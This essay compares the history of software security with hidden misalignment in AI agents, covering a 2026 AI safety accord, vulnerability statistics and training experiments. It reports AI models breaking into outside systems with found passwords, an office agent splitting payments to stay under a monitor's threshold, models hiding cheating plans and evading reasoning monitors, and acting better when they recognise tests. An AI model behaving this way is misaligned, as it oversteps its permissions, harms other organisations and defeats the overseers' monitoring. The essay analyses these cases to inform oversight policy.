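On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into several organisations, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of control:

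1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

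The accord names alignment, but an auditor who checks whether controls operate as intended may learn little about a hidden flaw. Suppose the office agent's maker has a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the agent pays more than 500 dollars without approval. The auditor tries a payment of 600 dollars, the alarm goes off, and the control passes, even though two payments of 450 dollars each would not set it off.

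The companies also left open who may do the audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord established no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one could hire a firm that had helped design the controls being audited. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so stricter rules on auditors could well bring it business. Her point still follows from the accord's text, and it matches what happened when software vendors chose their own laboratories.

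On 3 December the signatories met administration officials and agreed on deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company would form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies would have minimum standards for those controls, and they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. These deadlines make the accord much easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since a reporter can ask in January who each company's auditor is. But a company can meet all of them even if its auditor does a cursory review and finds nothing.

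Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that a company that breaks its commitments may face claims for deceptive practices, and that a listed company may face SEC action if it materially misled investors. The Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The legal risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make vague ones, because a regulator could disprove a claim to have hired an auditor by 31 December far more easily than a claim to have aimed for a board review.

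Outsiders cannot check whether a promise is kept if its terms are secret. In June the president ordered a separate voluntary scheme under which the government reviews frontier models before their release. In a coalition letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked him to publish the framework behind the scheme.

### The pledges compared

| Pledge | What companies promised | Can an outsider check? | Deadline | Consequence of failure | Does it reach flaws nobody can see? |
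|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | Progress on seven security goals | Some goals, such as default passwords | One year after signing | An explanation to CISA | Yes, where a vendor removes a whole class of vulnerability |
| White House, 2023 | Red-teaming, security, public reporting and other measures | Only what companies publish | None | None set | Only if red-teaming happens to expose them |
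| Seoul, 2024 | A safety framework, and no models with unmanageable risks | The framework, but hardly the decisions made under it | February 2025 for the framework | None set | Only if the company's own assessment finds them |
| Company frameworks | Evaluations, safeguards and conditions for halting | The text, and whatever results the company publishes | When a model reaches a set level of risk | The company may revise the promise | Partly, because safeguards can depend on abilities alone |
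| White House accord, 2026 | Controls, an internal team, an auditor and a board committee | Whether they exist, but not necessarily what they find | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Possible claims for deception | Only if auditors test whether the monitoring can catch them |

CISA's pledge covered flaws nobody had found because programmers know practices that prevent certain kinds of mistakes throughout a program. No AI developer can yet promise to eliminate a class of misalignment, since researchers cannot reliably train a model to behave as intended. A pledge about alignment therefore has to commit developers to searching for flaws.

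### Do pledges lead to laws or delay them?

Supporters of pledges can point to Britain, where the government published a voluntary code of practice in 2018 with thirteen guidelines for consumer devices that connect to the internet. Manufacturers could try the guidelines and object to any that didn't work, and since April 2024 the law has required the top three. Companies may not ship devices with a universal default password, must tell people how to report flaws, and must say how long they will provide security updates. An inspector can check each of these without seeing the product's code.

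AI safety frameworks have followed a similar route. Anthropic voluntarily published one in 2023, sixteen companies promised them in Seoul, and California and New York then wrote them into law. Legislators could require a document that developers already knew how to write. But California's law sets no minimum standard for the frameworks, so less than two months after it took effect, Anthropic could drop its promise to pause.

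Pledges can also become binding without legislation. Arnold & Porter note that buyers may copy them into contracts, and that over time the pledges may become the industry standard for judging whether a company took reasonable care. Such a standard could affect companies that never signed.

The case against voluntary pledges is that they give governments a reason not to legislate. At the time of the Seoul summit, Fortune (2024) quoted a letter whose signatories argued that experience favoured "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures". The 2026 accord illustrates their concern. According to Baker Botts, the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation in favour of what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. Members of Congress who oppose a bill can now argue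 that the companies are already doing what it would require.

It is hard to show that the accord has delayed any particular law. The administration opposed broad legislation before anyone signed, so the accord may not have replaced any law. Illinois passed its audit law despite the 2023 commitments, and Congress is still considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say shares many of the accord's principles. Pledges seem most likely to delay a law when legislators are undecided and nobody is measuring whether companies keep them. Nobody had measured this for the White House commitments until Wang and colleagues scored compliance.

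If legislators copy the accord, they will copy its gaps too, so the minimum standards the six companies choose in January matter beyond those companies. The standards could include the planted-flaw test that a regulator might otherwise have to impose. Each company would promise to take the test before every major release and to publish how many of the planted flaws it found, even if it found few.

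## Whether software security improved, and what improved it

Pressure on vendors from pledges, lawsuits or large buyers is worth copying only if it made software safer. Nobody can count the flaws that remain in a program, so researchers use indirect measures, each of which can improve while security stays the same.

### Measures that mislead

| Sign of improvement | How it could appear without any improvement | How real improvement could hide it |
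|---|---|---|
| Fewer known flaws per line of code | Fewer people search | More people search and find more of what is left |
| Flaws survive for less time | The program is young, so none of its flaws can be old | Programmers stop adding flaws, so the remaining ones are old |
| Exploits cost more | More governments want to buy them | New tools make them cheaper to write |
| Fewer breaches | Companies don't notice them | New laws make companies report them |
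| Lower losses | Spies steal secrets that nobody puts a price on | Businesses move more work online, so each attack costs more |

Counts of flaws also depend on what a vendor calls a vulnerability. Hackaday (2026) describes a malformed app, found by the security company Bitdefender, that makes an Android phone crash repeatedly as soon as somebody installs it. Most owners would have to wipe the phone to stop the crashes. Google closed the report as not a security issue, although Bitdefender points out that Google had treated a similar bug as one in 2016.

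Two measures of security can rank the same programs differently. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues compared OpenBSD, a free operating system, with the Firefox web browser. The median flaw lasted 308 days between release and patch in Firefox and 477 days in OpenBSD, so Firefox looks better by that measure. But Firefox contained on average about 46 undiscovered flaws per million lines of code, and OpenBSD about 4.

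Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from 12.5 billion dollars in 2023 to 16.6 billion in 2024, but these figures cover far more than software security failures. The largest category was investment fraud, which secure software would not have stopped because victims usually send the money themselves.

### Old flaws in OpenBSD

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla tested four operating systems and found that the rate at which people discovered flaws declined in only one, where other factors could explain it. People might therefore keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test on OpenBSD, whose developers had long put security first. If reports did not decline there, they would presumably not decline in less careful projects either.

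They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each one back to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version they studied. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the seven and a half years and 28 in the second.

A statistical model fitted to the discovery dates estimates that people found one old flaw every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It also estimates that they had found 67.6 percent of the old flaws, which implies that about 42 remained. The rate fell slowly, and half of the old flaws that people found had gone undiscovered for at least 2.6 years.

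Anderson and Moore describe this study as covering six years of FreeBSD. The decline became statistically significant at the end of the sixth year.

Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people searched for vulnerabilities. If volunteers had spent half as many hours searching in the later years, reports might have halved without any improvement in security. Reports for OpenSSL rose after Heartbleed because it drew new attention.

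Shi and colleagues extended the study to 2020, covering 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. The number of flaws per line fell over time in both programs, but in newly written code it fluctuated without a clear trend. They conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. On this evidence, the programs improved mainly because people kept repairing old code. The latest versions may also look better than they are, since people have had less time to find their flaws.

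A broader study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), is less encouraging. It estimated how long flaws had survived in eleven open-source projects, using a collection of 5,914 vulnerabilities. The average was about four years, and project averages ranged from two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, to almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The average age of the flaws that developers fixed rose by about 43 days a year.

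That rise has two possible explanations. Developers may be adding fewer flaws, so that the ones left to fix are old. If they stopped adding flaws, the average age at repair would rise by a year every year. Or they may be adding flaws as fast as they remove them, while the code as a whole gets older. If the first explanation were right, young flaws would become rarer among those fixed. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the distribution of ages kept the same shape, so they think the second explanation is more likely. They also found no effect of modern fuzzing tools on how long memory flaws survive in Linux, although one such tool had led to more than 3,000 fixed bugs. Most of those bugs never received a public vulnerability record, so the study did not include them.

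Some flaws arise because programmers are overloaded. The flaws studied in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* took an average of at least four separate changes to create. Developers with heavy workloads made most of those changes, often during maintenance. Half of the flaws stayed in place for more than a year.

### Microsoft after the worms of 2001

In 2001 two worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread through Microsoft's web server software. Code Red infected hundreds of thousands of servers in July, and Nimda followed in September. The research firm Gartner then advised companies hit by both to consider replacing the product.

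In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. The company stopped most work on Windows for several weeks while its programmers took security training and reviewed old code. In 2004 it began requiring most internet-facing products to follow a process called the Security Development Lifecycle. Teams had to list possible attacks on a product before writing code, and programmers had to avoid certain risky functions and run tools that search for common mistakes. Security specialists reviewed each product before release and could hold it back.

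By Microsoft's own count, Windows Server 2003 needed fewer than half as many serious security bulletins as Windows 2000 over the same period after release. That is a large gain, but Microsoft chose the measure, and the comparison does not show how much of it came from better code and how much from safer default settings. For example, the new version came with its web server switched off, which protects customers even if the web server has as many flaws as before. Microsoft's review also missed important flaws, including one in Windows Server 2003 that the Blaster worm used in August 2003.

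Anderson and Moore's theory that platform vendors add security once they have captured their market offers another reason for the timing. By 2002 Windows dominated personal computers, so a delay was less risky for Microsoft. The worms explain why the reform began that winter.

The reform did not last in every part of the company. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, created in 2016, to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The US State Department detected the intrusion first, using detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the panel that had studied Log4Shell, reported in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. A month later Microsoft's chief executive told staff to put security above all else, much as Gates had done 22 years before.

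### Memory safety in Android

Many serious vulnerabilities are *memory-safety* flaws, in which a program reads or writes a part of the computer's memory that it should not. In the older languages C and C++, programmers must prevent these flaws themselves. Rust, a newer language, checks most code automatically and will not build a program that breaks its rules.

Google began moving new Android code to Rust and other safer languages. Memory-safety flaws made up more than 70 percent of Android's vulnerabilities from 2019 to 2021 and less than 20 percent in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not shrink merely because other flaws became more common.

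Google did not have to rewrite the old code to achieve this. If flaws survive for four years on average, as in the projects Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, about 22 percent of the remaining ones are found each year. With no new flaws added, 223 reports a year would fall to about 66 after five years. Android's reports fell slightly further, even though its developers were still writing some C++.

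Vander Stoep's estimate for Rust itself rests on a single flaw, which Google fixed before release. One flaw in about 5 million lines is 0.2 per million, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. With only one case, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million, still about 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but that could hardly account for a gap this large.

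The safer language also saved time. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, which makes the comparison fairer, though Google's engineers chose which projects to write in Rust.

Exploit prices suggest that phones became harder to break into. The broker Zerodium offered 1 million dollars in 2015 for a way to take over an up-to-date iPhone remotely, and 2 million in 2019. Demand from governments probably also grew in those years, which may explain part of the increase. Prices for other targets stayed far lower, and AI has since made Linux exploits cheap to produce.

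### A thousand fixes in a month

On 10 November 2026 Microsoft released fixes for 1,093 vulnerabilities, bringing its total for the year above 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). The company credited AI with helping it find so many. IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a count by the news site BleepingComputer, reports a year-on-year increase of 1,860.32%.

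| Month | Microsoft fixes in 2025 | Microsoft fixes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 159 | 112 |
| May | 78 | 137 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 |

Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*, also uses the higher November figure. The total depends on the method of counting (IT-Administrator, *Microsoft-Patch-Flut im November*, 2026). The two figures differ by the 142 flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser that BleepingComputer included. The Chinese summary gives a total of 5,155 for January to November, but its monthly figures add up to 5,425. Comparisons over time are also inexact because Microsoft stopped listing flaws in Chromium, on which Edge is built, after their number rose sharply, as Rapid7 (2026) noted in June. None of this could account for a total more than four times the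 previous year's.

The Stack (2026) attributes July's surge in fixes to the powerful cybersecurity models that Anthropic and OpenAI released earlier in the year. Most of these flaws had presumably been in the products for some time, so the 2025 rate of roughly 100 fixes a month reflected how many flaws people could find and repair, and was a poor guide to how many existed. Two decades after Microsoft's reform, its products still contained thousands of vulnerabilities that neither the company nor its customers knew about.

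Attackers had used very few of them. Only one of the November flaws, in the email program Outlook, was known to be under attack when Microsoft fixed it. Krebs reports that in 2026 CISA added 217 vulnerabilities to its list of those known to be exploited. About 95,000 new vulnerability records appeared that year, or about 440 for each addition to the list. The ratio is rough, because the list can include flaws from earlier years, attackers may yet use the new ones, and CISA can list only flaws that somebody has noticed being attacked.

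So the number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger. An attacker who already has one working way into a program gains little from a second, which was part of Rescorla's case against searching for flaws. But repairs can be worth the money even if attackers would exploit only a small share of flaws. Suppose finding and fixing a flaw costs 5,000 dollars and one flaw in 440 would otherwise be exploited. The repair is worthwhile if an exploited flaw does more than 2.2 million dollars of damage on average. For a vendor that bears a tenth of the damage, the average would have to exceed 22 million dollars. Such a vendor could leave most of its flaws unfixed and seldom regret it, which is the pattern the argument by precedent predicts.

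The low share may also reflect how quickly defenders acted. In September, Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities, said his team had "not seen a correlating spike in active exploits — yet" (CyberScoop, 2026). That can change quickly for a single product. By 9 November attackers were using the ten-year-old OpenSSH flaw to install a backdoor, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch. According to Hackaday, OpenSSH's developers report that other researchers have independently found flaws that AI tools had already identified. The developers now plan to publish fixes more often instead of saving them up.

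### What caused the gains

Microsoft improved its software security after attacks, but earlier attacks had not been enough to prompt such changes. In 1988 the Morris worm disabled a large part of the early internet, partly by exploiting a memory-safety flaw, yet C, which allows such flaws, remained the standard language for operating systems. The worms of 2001, by contrast, hit companies that depended on their servers and could identify the product that had failed.

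Those companies had some power over Microsoft because they could replace its web server with Apache, which was free. Home users of Windows had no comparable alternative, but they benefited anyway because the home and server versions shared much of their code. Customers' demands therefore mattered most where an attack was visible and another product was available.

Governments had less influence as buyers on the code itself, as their evaluations in the 1980s and 1990s showed. They had more success when they demanded something specific. For example, after the State Department's discovery in 2023, and under pressure from CISA, Microsoft agreed to give more customers the detailed logs at no extra charge.

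Regulation mostly arrived too late to explain the early gains. California's breach notification law took effect after Microsoft had begun its reform, and the main security duties in Europe's Cyber Resilience Act do not apply yet. Vendors are probably preparing for them, though. Hans de Vries of the EU's cybersecurity agency calls security by design "the license to do business right now", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

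Cheaper methods may explain as much of the improvement as pressure does. In the Gordon-Loeb formula used earlier, a vendor facing a 10 million dollar loss spent about 607,000 dollars and lowered the chance of a successful attack to 7 percent. If a new tool made each dollar ten times as effective, the vendor would spend only about 214,000 dollars and lower the chance to 2.2 percent. Its customers would be safer even though it spent about a third as much and cared no more about their losses. Rust had the further advantage that the safer method was also quicker to use.

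Some vendors also became victims of insecure software. Google disclosed in 2010 that hackers in China had broken into its systems. A company that runs its own programs on millions of servers loses money and secrets when those programs fail, so it bears part of the harm that would otherwise fall on others. It can also install a patch everywhere without waiting for customers. These advantages were not always enough, since Microsoft ran the email service whose messages the hackers read in 2023.

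### Phones, routers and factories

These pressures did not reach every kind of product.

| | Phones and browsers | Home routers | Industrial equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long people keep it | A few years for a phone, with frequent new browser versions | Often until it breaks | Often decades |
| Who installs patches | Mostly the vendor, automatically | Often the owner, who may never think of it | Engineers, who may have to stop production |
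| What the vendor earns after the sale | Advertising, subscriptions and app sales | Usually little | Often service contracts |
| Who notices an attack | Researchers and the vendor, across many copies | Often only the target | The operator, if something stops working |

In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, largely by trying factory-set passwords, and used them to knock major websites offline. The devices' owners had little reason to complain, because the attacks mainly harmed others. Britain banned universal default passwords on such devices in April 2024, more than seven years later. Microsoft, by contrast, had made security a priority within months of the Nimda worm, which harmed its own customers.

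The security of companies' network equipment has also lagged. Krebs reports that 44 percent of exploited flaws are in IT management tools and edge devices, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Professional buyers choose edge devices, many of which are security products such as firewalls. That fits a lemons market, in which expertise helps little because buyers cannot see how well a vendor has written its code.

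Industrial equipment suffered fewer visible attacks, so operators had less reason to demand better products. Attacks on it are becoming harder to ignore. In November, France accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of sabotaging supermarket refrigeration in October, and its foreign minister called the sabotage the first large-scale cyberattack of this kind on French territory. Even if manufacturers began writing safer code at once, much of the old equipment would stay in use for years.

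### How far the market corrected it

Gates's message came just over 13 years after the Morris worm, and memory-safety flaws fell below a fifth of Android's total 37 years after the worm. Customers and vendors got only an intermittent signal in that time, from attacks that stopped people's work and that engineers could trace to a named product.

Microsoft's reform is the best evidence for the rival reading, in which exposure leads customers to punish a vendor and the vendor improves. That reading fits the rest of the record less well. Britain had to legislate against the routers' default passwords, and a government department discovered the theft of Microsoft's key. Rust came out of Mozilla, the non-profit-owned maker of Firefox, as a free, open-source project. In 2026 AI tools exposed thousands of flaws for which no customer had punished Microsoft.

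It is fair to say the market corrected underinvestment in security at a few large vendors that had continuing relationships with their customers, but only after attacks had made the damage visible. Where victims had no relationship with the vendor, or nobody noticed the harm, security improved only after a law or a cheaper tool arrived, and in much of the router and industrial markets the improvement is still incomplete.

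## Where hidden misalignment differs from a software vulnerability

Visible attacks pushed some software vendors to stop neglecting security, and AI developers might respond the same way if hidden misalignment behaved like a software vulnerability. But the two differ in several ways, some of which make neglect more likely than it was in software and others less likely.

### A flaw that can act

A misaligned agent can take steps of its own, whereas the router's missing password check does nothing until somebody sends the right request. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed before selling shares to the public. During a safety test, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to take control of another organisation's system, then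 collected more passwords and changed settings, although no programmer had written any of those steps.

Testing is less effective per dollar when a model can recognise tests, so a developer that counts only its own savings will spend less on testing. Software has had disguised flaws too, such as the xz backdoor, but a person had to plan that disguise, whereas a model could learn to behave well under observation without anybody intending it.

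A flaw that acts leaves traces, which make it easier to find than a passive flaw if its actions look strange, but harder if they look like ordinary work. The sessions in which Anthropic's models reached outside systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and staff could search the records afterwards. The office agent's records, however, look like ordinary bookkeeping.

### Rules that nobody finished writing

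The router company never wrote down that a request without a password must fail, but no engineer would defend the missing check once somebody pointed it out. It is harder to settle how an AI system is meant to behave. The office agent had a bill due at midnight and no manager to ask, so it had to either pay late or break its limit, and its developer may never have said which was worse. A developer that doesn't want to act on a finding can therefore call it a question of interpretation.

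Software teams can settle some of these questions early with little effort. *Security Mindset* describes asking teams to write at least three "abuser stories" for every new feature, such as a customer who pays minus 100 dollars and then wants a refund. The office agent's team might have asked what happens when an invoice arrives at night, or when paying in two parts would avoid the limit. Either question would have led the team to write a rule before release, but the method covers only failures that somebody on the team can imagine.

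Developers could also judge outcomes rather than motives. Piao and colleagues describe a school of thought in which how a failure happens matters less than whether it violates a security property. On that view, nobody needs to know why the agent split the invoice, because 900 dollars left the account without approval.

### Patching and retraining

An engineer can read the router's one-line patch and see why it works, but Piao and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI models can be "patched" at all. They cite Boucher and colleagues, who reported that one invisible change to a text's encoding could mislead several commercial language systems. Most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

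Software repairs can also treat a symptom and leave the cause. The same practitioner tested one organisation's website every year and always found the same flaw, which let an attacker's code run in other visitors' browsers. The developers kept adding filters against the latest attack they had seen instead of making the page treat all user input as plain text. But the tester could prove each year that the flaw was still there, whereas a retrained model may have learned to pass the test that should reveal any remaining misalignment.

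Suppose the office agent exceeds its payment limit 100 times a month where customers notice and 50 times where they don't. Customers complain, and the developer retrains the agent.

| | Violations customers notice | Violations nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 50 |
| After, if the agent learned to keep to the limit | 10 | 5 |
| After, if it learned to keep to the limit when someone may check | 10 | 50 |

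The developer sees only the first column, which is the same in both outcomes.

Training can hide misalignment without removing it. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer wrote the plan down. In a more encouraging experiment that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to follow written rules against acting covertly, and covert actions fell from 13 percent of test runs to 0.4 percent. But o3 acted covertly less often when it believed it was being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that recognising tests explained part of the fall, though a drop that large probably includes some real improvement.

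In 2026, evidence from released models was mixed. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, quotes OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to OpenAI, the model performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some of them, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz infers that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming less trustworthy. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the newer model behaves worse in real use.

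Software vendors usually knew when they had left a vulnerability unpatched, but an AI developer that retrains a model until the complaints stop may sincerely believe that it has fixed the problem. This makes neglect of hidden misalignment more likely.

### Failures that nobody survives

Software vendors learned from decades of worms and break-ins that harmed people but left the industry intact. Even so, progress was slow. By the practitioner's account, the industry needed many examples of cross-site scripting, a website flaw, before most developers understood the right fix. Alignment researchers may not get many examples of the worst failures. Based on 20 years of watching software fail, the practitioner expects the first real one to have a high chance of killing everyone, but admits to having no exact chain of events in mind.

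Suppose a company knows that one of its ten products has a serious flaw but not which one. Reviewing each product costs $1 million. If the company waits, an attack will reveal the flawed product, cause $3 million in damage and require a $1 million repair, so waiting saves $6 million compared with reviewing all ten. If the first failure would cost $1 billion, the company should review everything. If nobody would be left to make the repair, waiting has no value. Waiting for attacks to reveal flaws was sensible for ordinary software, but it is dangerous for a company that cannot tell which kind of failure it faces.

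The router company's managers lost nothing when the bookshop went offline, but an AI company's managers would suffer in a worldwide disaster along with everybody else. This gives them a personal reason to be careful, apart from shareholders' financial interests. That reason is weaker if they believe a rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

The failures of summer 2026 were survivable, and OpenAI learned from them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation. Those failures were break-ins, which the victims or the records could reveal.

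### The security practitioner's case and the replies

The practitioner used to tell programmers that "security doesn't happen by accident", and applies the same rule to alignment. Unless someone designs a system to withstand a particular failure, it will fail that way, though luck may delay it. After a decade of failing to solve software security, the practitioner looked for scalable ways to make whole classes of mistake impossible, and found them for only about 80 percent of web application vulnerabilities. Many worked by taking powers away from programmers, such as direct control of memory. The equivalent for AI would be to limit what models can do, which most research programmes would resist. The practitioner's essay describes alignment as several orders of magnitude harder than software security.

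The practitioner's rule is too strong as a claim about AI. Models learn much acceptable behaviour from human writing without any developer specifying it, and training does not search for gaps as an attacker would. A model would work against its developers only if it were already misaligned. But the office agent's flaw needed no attacker, only trials that the agent could recognise, so a weaker form of the rule that does not assume an attacker still holds.

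*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes an argument published in early 2023 by the economist Robin Hanson, one of the best-known sceptics of AI risk. Hanson expects the world economy to start growing much faster sometime in the next few centuries, probably because of AI. From past shifts he estimates that this one will take about a decade, which he thinks gives "today's standard big computer system testing practices" enough time to expose alignment problems. He argues that large organisations are already more capable than any one person, that competition keeps them tolerably under control, and that people learn to control systems by using them. Since nobody in 1500 could have done much to prepare for the weapons of the twentieth century, he thinks most of the money would be better saved for later.

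Hanson also thinks the disaster scenario requires too many unlikely events to coincide. A single company has to stumble on an innovation that rivals cannot copy, and its system has to outgrow the rest of the world and turn out to have quite different aims despite having passed its tests. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he worries that so much early alarm will lead the public to dismiss the danger if it ever becomes acute.

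The replies depend partly on how powerful AI could become, which the software record can't settle, but the record is relevant to testing. In the comments below the essay, a defender of Hanson's view argued that almost every business tracks its revenue closely and would investigate if many customers left. A commenter who had written software answered that companies fix the bugs whose cost they can measure, such as those in payment and registration pages, and that their attention elsewhere is spotty. Customers also find it expensive to switch and rarely have more than a few comparable products to choose from. Heartbleed, which sat in public code for two years, supports this answer.

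Events since 2023 support both sides. People found the break-ins of 2026 within months, and no model became more powerful than its developer, much as Hanson would have predicted. But his argument depends on a slow transition. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought that help from AI was much of the reason. That is far from a transformation of the world economy, but it makes a slow transition over a decade less safe to assume.

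Other sceptics argue that caution already slows AI where mistakes are serious. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this view but quotes the sceptics' main example, a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal validation and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals could discover the failure because patients became ill, but the office agent's customer would have no comparable warning.

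### Developers as their own customers

AI developers use their own models constantly, often before anyone else can, whereas a vendor that never uses its own router learns little from the router's failures. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release, though more recent models have probably spent less time in internal use. Internal models may have access to training systems, security controls and the company's own code. If a model sabotaged any of these, the developer would be among the first harmed.

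This reduces the externality, but tracing matters more. In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, where one failure in ten was traced, doubling the vendor's stake would raise its security spending from $124,000 to $216,000. Tracing half of all failures instead would raise it to $400,000.

Developers are better placed than other customers to do the tracing because they own the records. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the internal traffic of Codex, its programming agent. Ordinary work is a better test than a made-up office scenario.

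A developer can miss a lot in its own systems. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* recounts that OpenAI trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, which OpenAI noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

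Delaney and colleagues warn that research sabotage could compound and be hard to detect, for example if a model tampered with its successor's training data. The developer would bear the harm without knowing there was a loss to prevent.

### Few companies and many copies

Britain's law on default passwords had to reach every maker of connected devices. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so changes at those few companies could cover most of the risk. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such changes spread through a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

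Amodei runs Anthropic and offers no figures. The mechanism is believable for practices visible to job candidates, such as publishing a safety plan, but a candidate cannot compare how thoroughly two companies search for hidden flaws. Each delay is also a serious disadvantage when there are few competitors, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei himself wrote in September that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

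Developers can also copy a model exactly. If the office agent splits an invoice, its developer can restore it to the moment before, make the manager's messages start arriving, and rerun it a thousand times, examining the model's internal activity in each run. A board of directors can't do this with a finance director it distrusts, so Hanson's comparison with organisations understates what AI developers can do. Copying is less of an advantage when the comparison is with software, because testers could always copy and rerun software too. Someone also has to suspect the agent before choosing which moment to rerun.

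### Whether fixing what customers see fixes the rest

The commercial case for optimism is that customers want agents that follow instructions and report honestly, so developers spend heavily on both. If the same training also removes hidden flaws, nobody has to detect those flaws or pay separately to fix them.

Rust gave Google's programmers faster code reviews and also prevented memory flaws that nobody would have noticed for years. AI training differs because it corrects only the behaviour that somebody scores, while Rust checks the code itself, including parts that seldom run.

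Whether training on observed behaviour also improves unobserved behaviour depends on why the agent misbehaves. If it splits invoices because it misunderstands what a limit is for, teaching it the purpose of limits will help whether or not anyone is checking. If it has learned that limits matter only when someone may check, more training on observed behaviour gives it no reason to change. The experiment with o3 provides some evidence that the benefit carries over, because the improvement extended to test situations unlike those in training. However, o3 may have recognised those situations as tests too.

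Even under a generous assumption, fixing what customers complain about leaves some hidden flaws in place. Suppose an agent has 100 hidden flaws, 80 of which share a cause with something customers complain about. If each round of ordinary improvement removes 90 percent of the flaws remaining in that group, 28 flaws are left after one round and about 21 after two. About 20 of those 21 share no cause with any complaint, so further rounds would not remove them. The developer sees complaints fall in both rounds and may expect the next round to help as much as the first did.

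Commercial pressure probably reduces hidden misalignment, perhaps by a lot at first. It is least useful against flaws that depend on whether someone is watching, because training on visible behaviour can produce those flaws.

### The pauses and the shelved release

AI developers gave up time and some revenue for safety in 2026. If they did so to repair flaws that nobody outside the companies had noticed, that would seriously weaken the argument by precedent.

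| Step | What came before it | What the company wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training in the summer | Its agents break into Hugging Face | Safeguards for training |
| Anthropic pauses some training, announced by 1 September | Claude takes unauthorised actions on the internet during tests | Safeguards for training |
| OpenAI halts training of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training gets limited internet access | Isolation from the internet |
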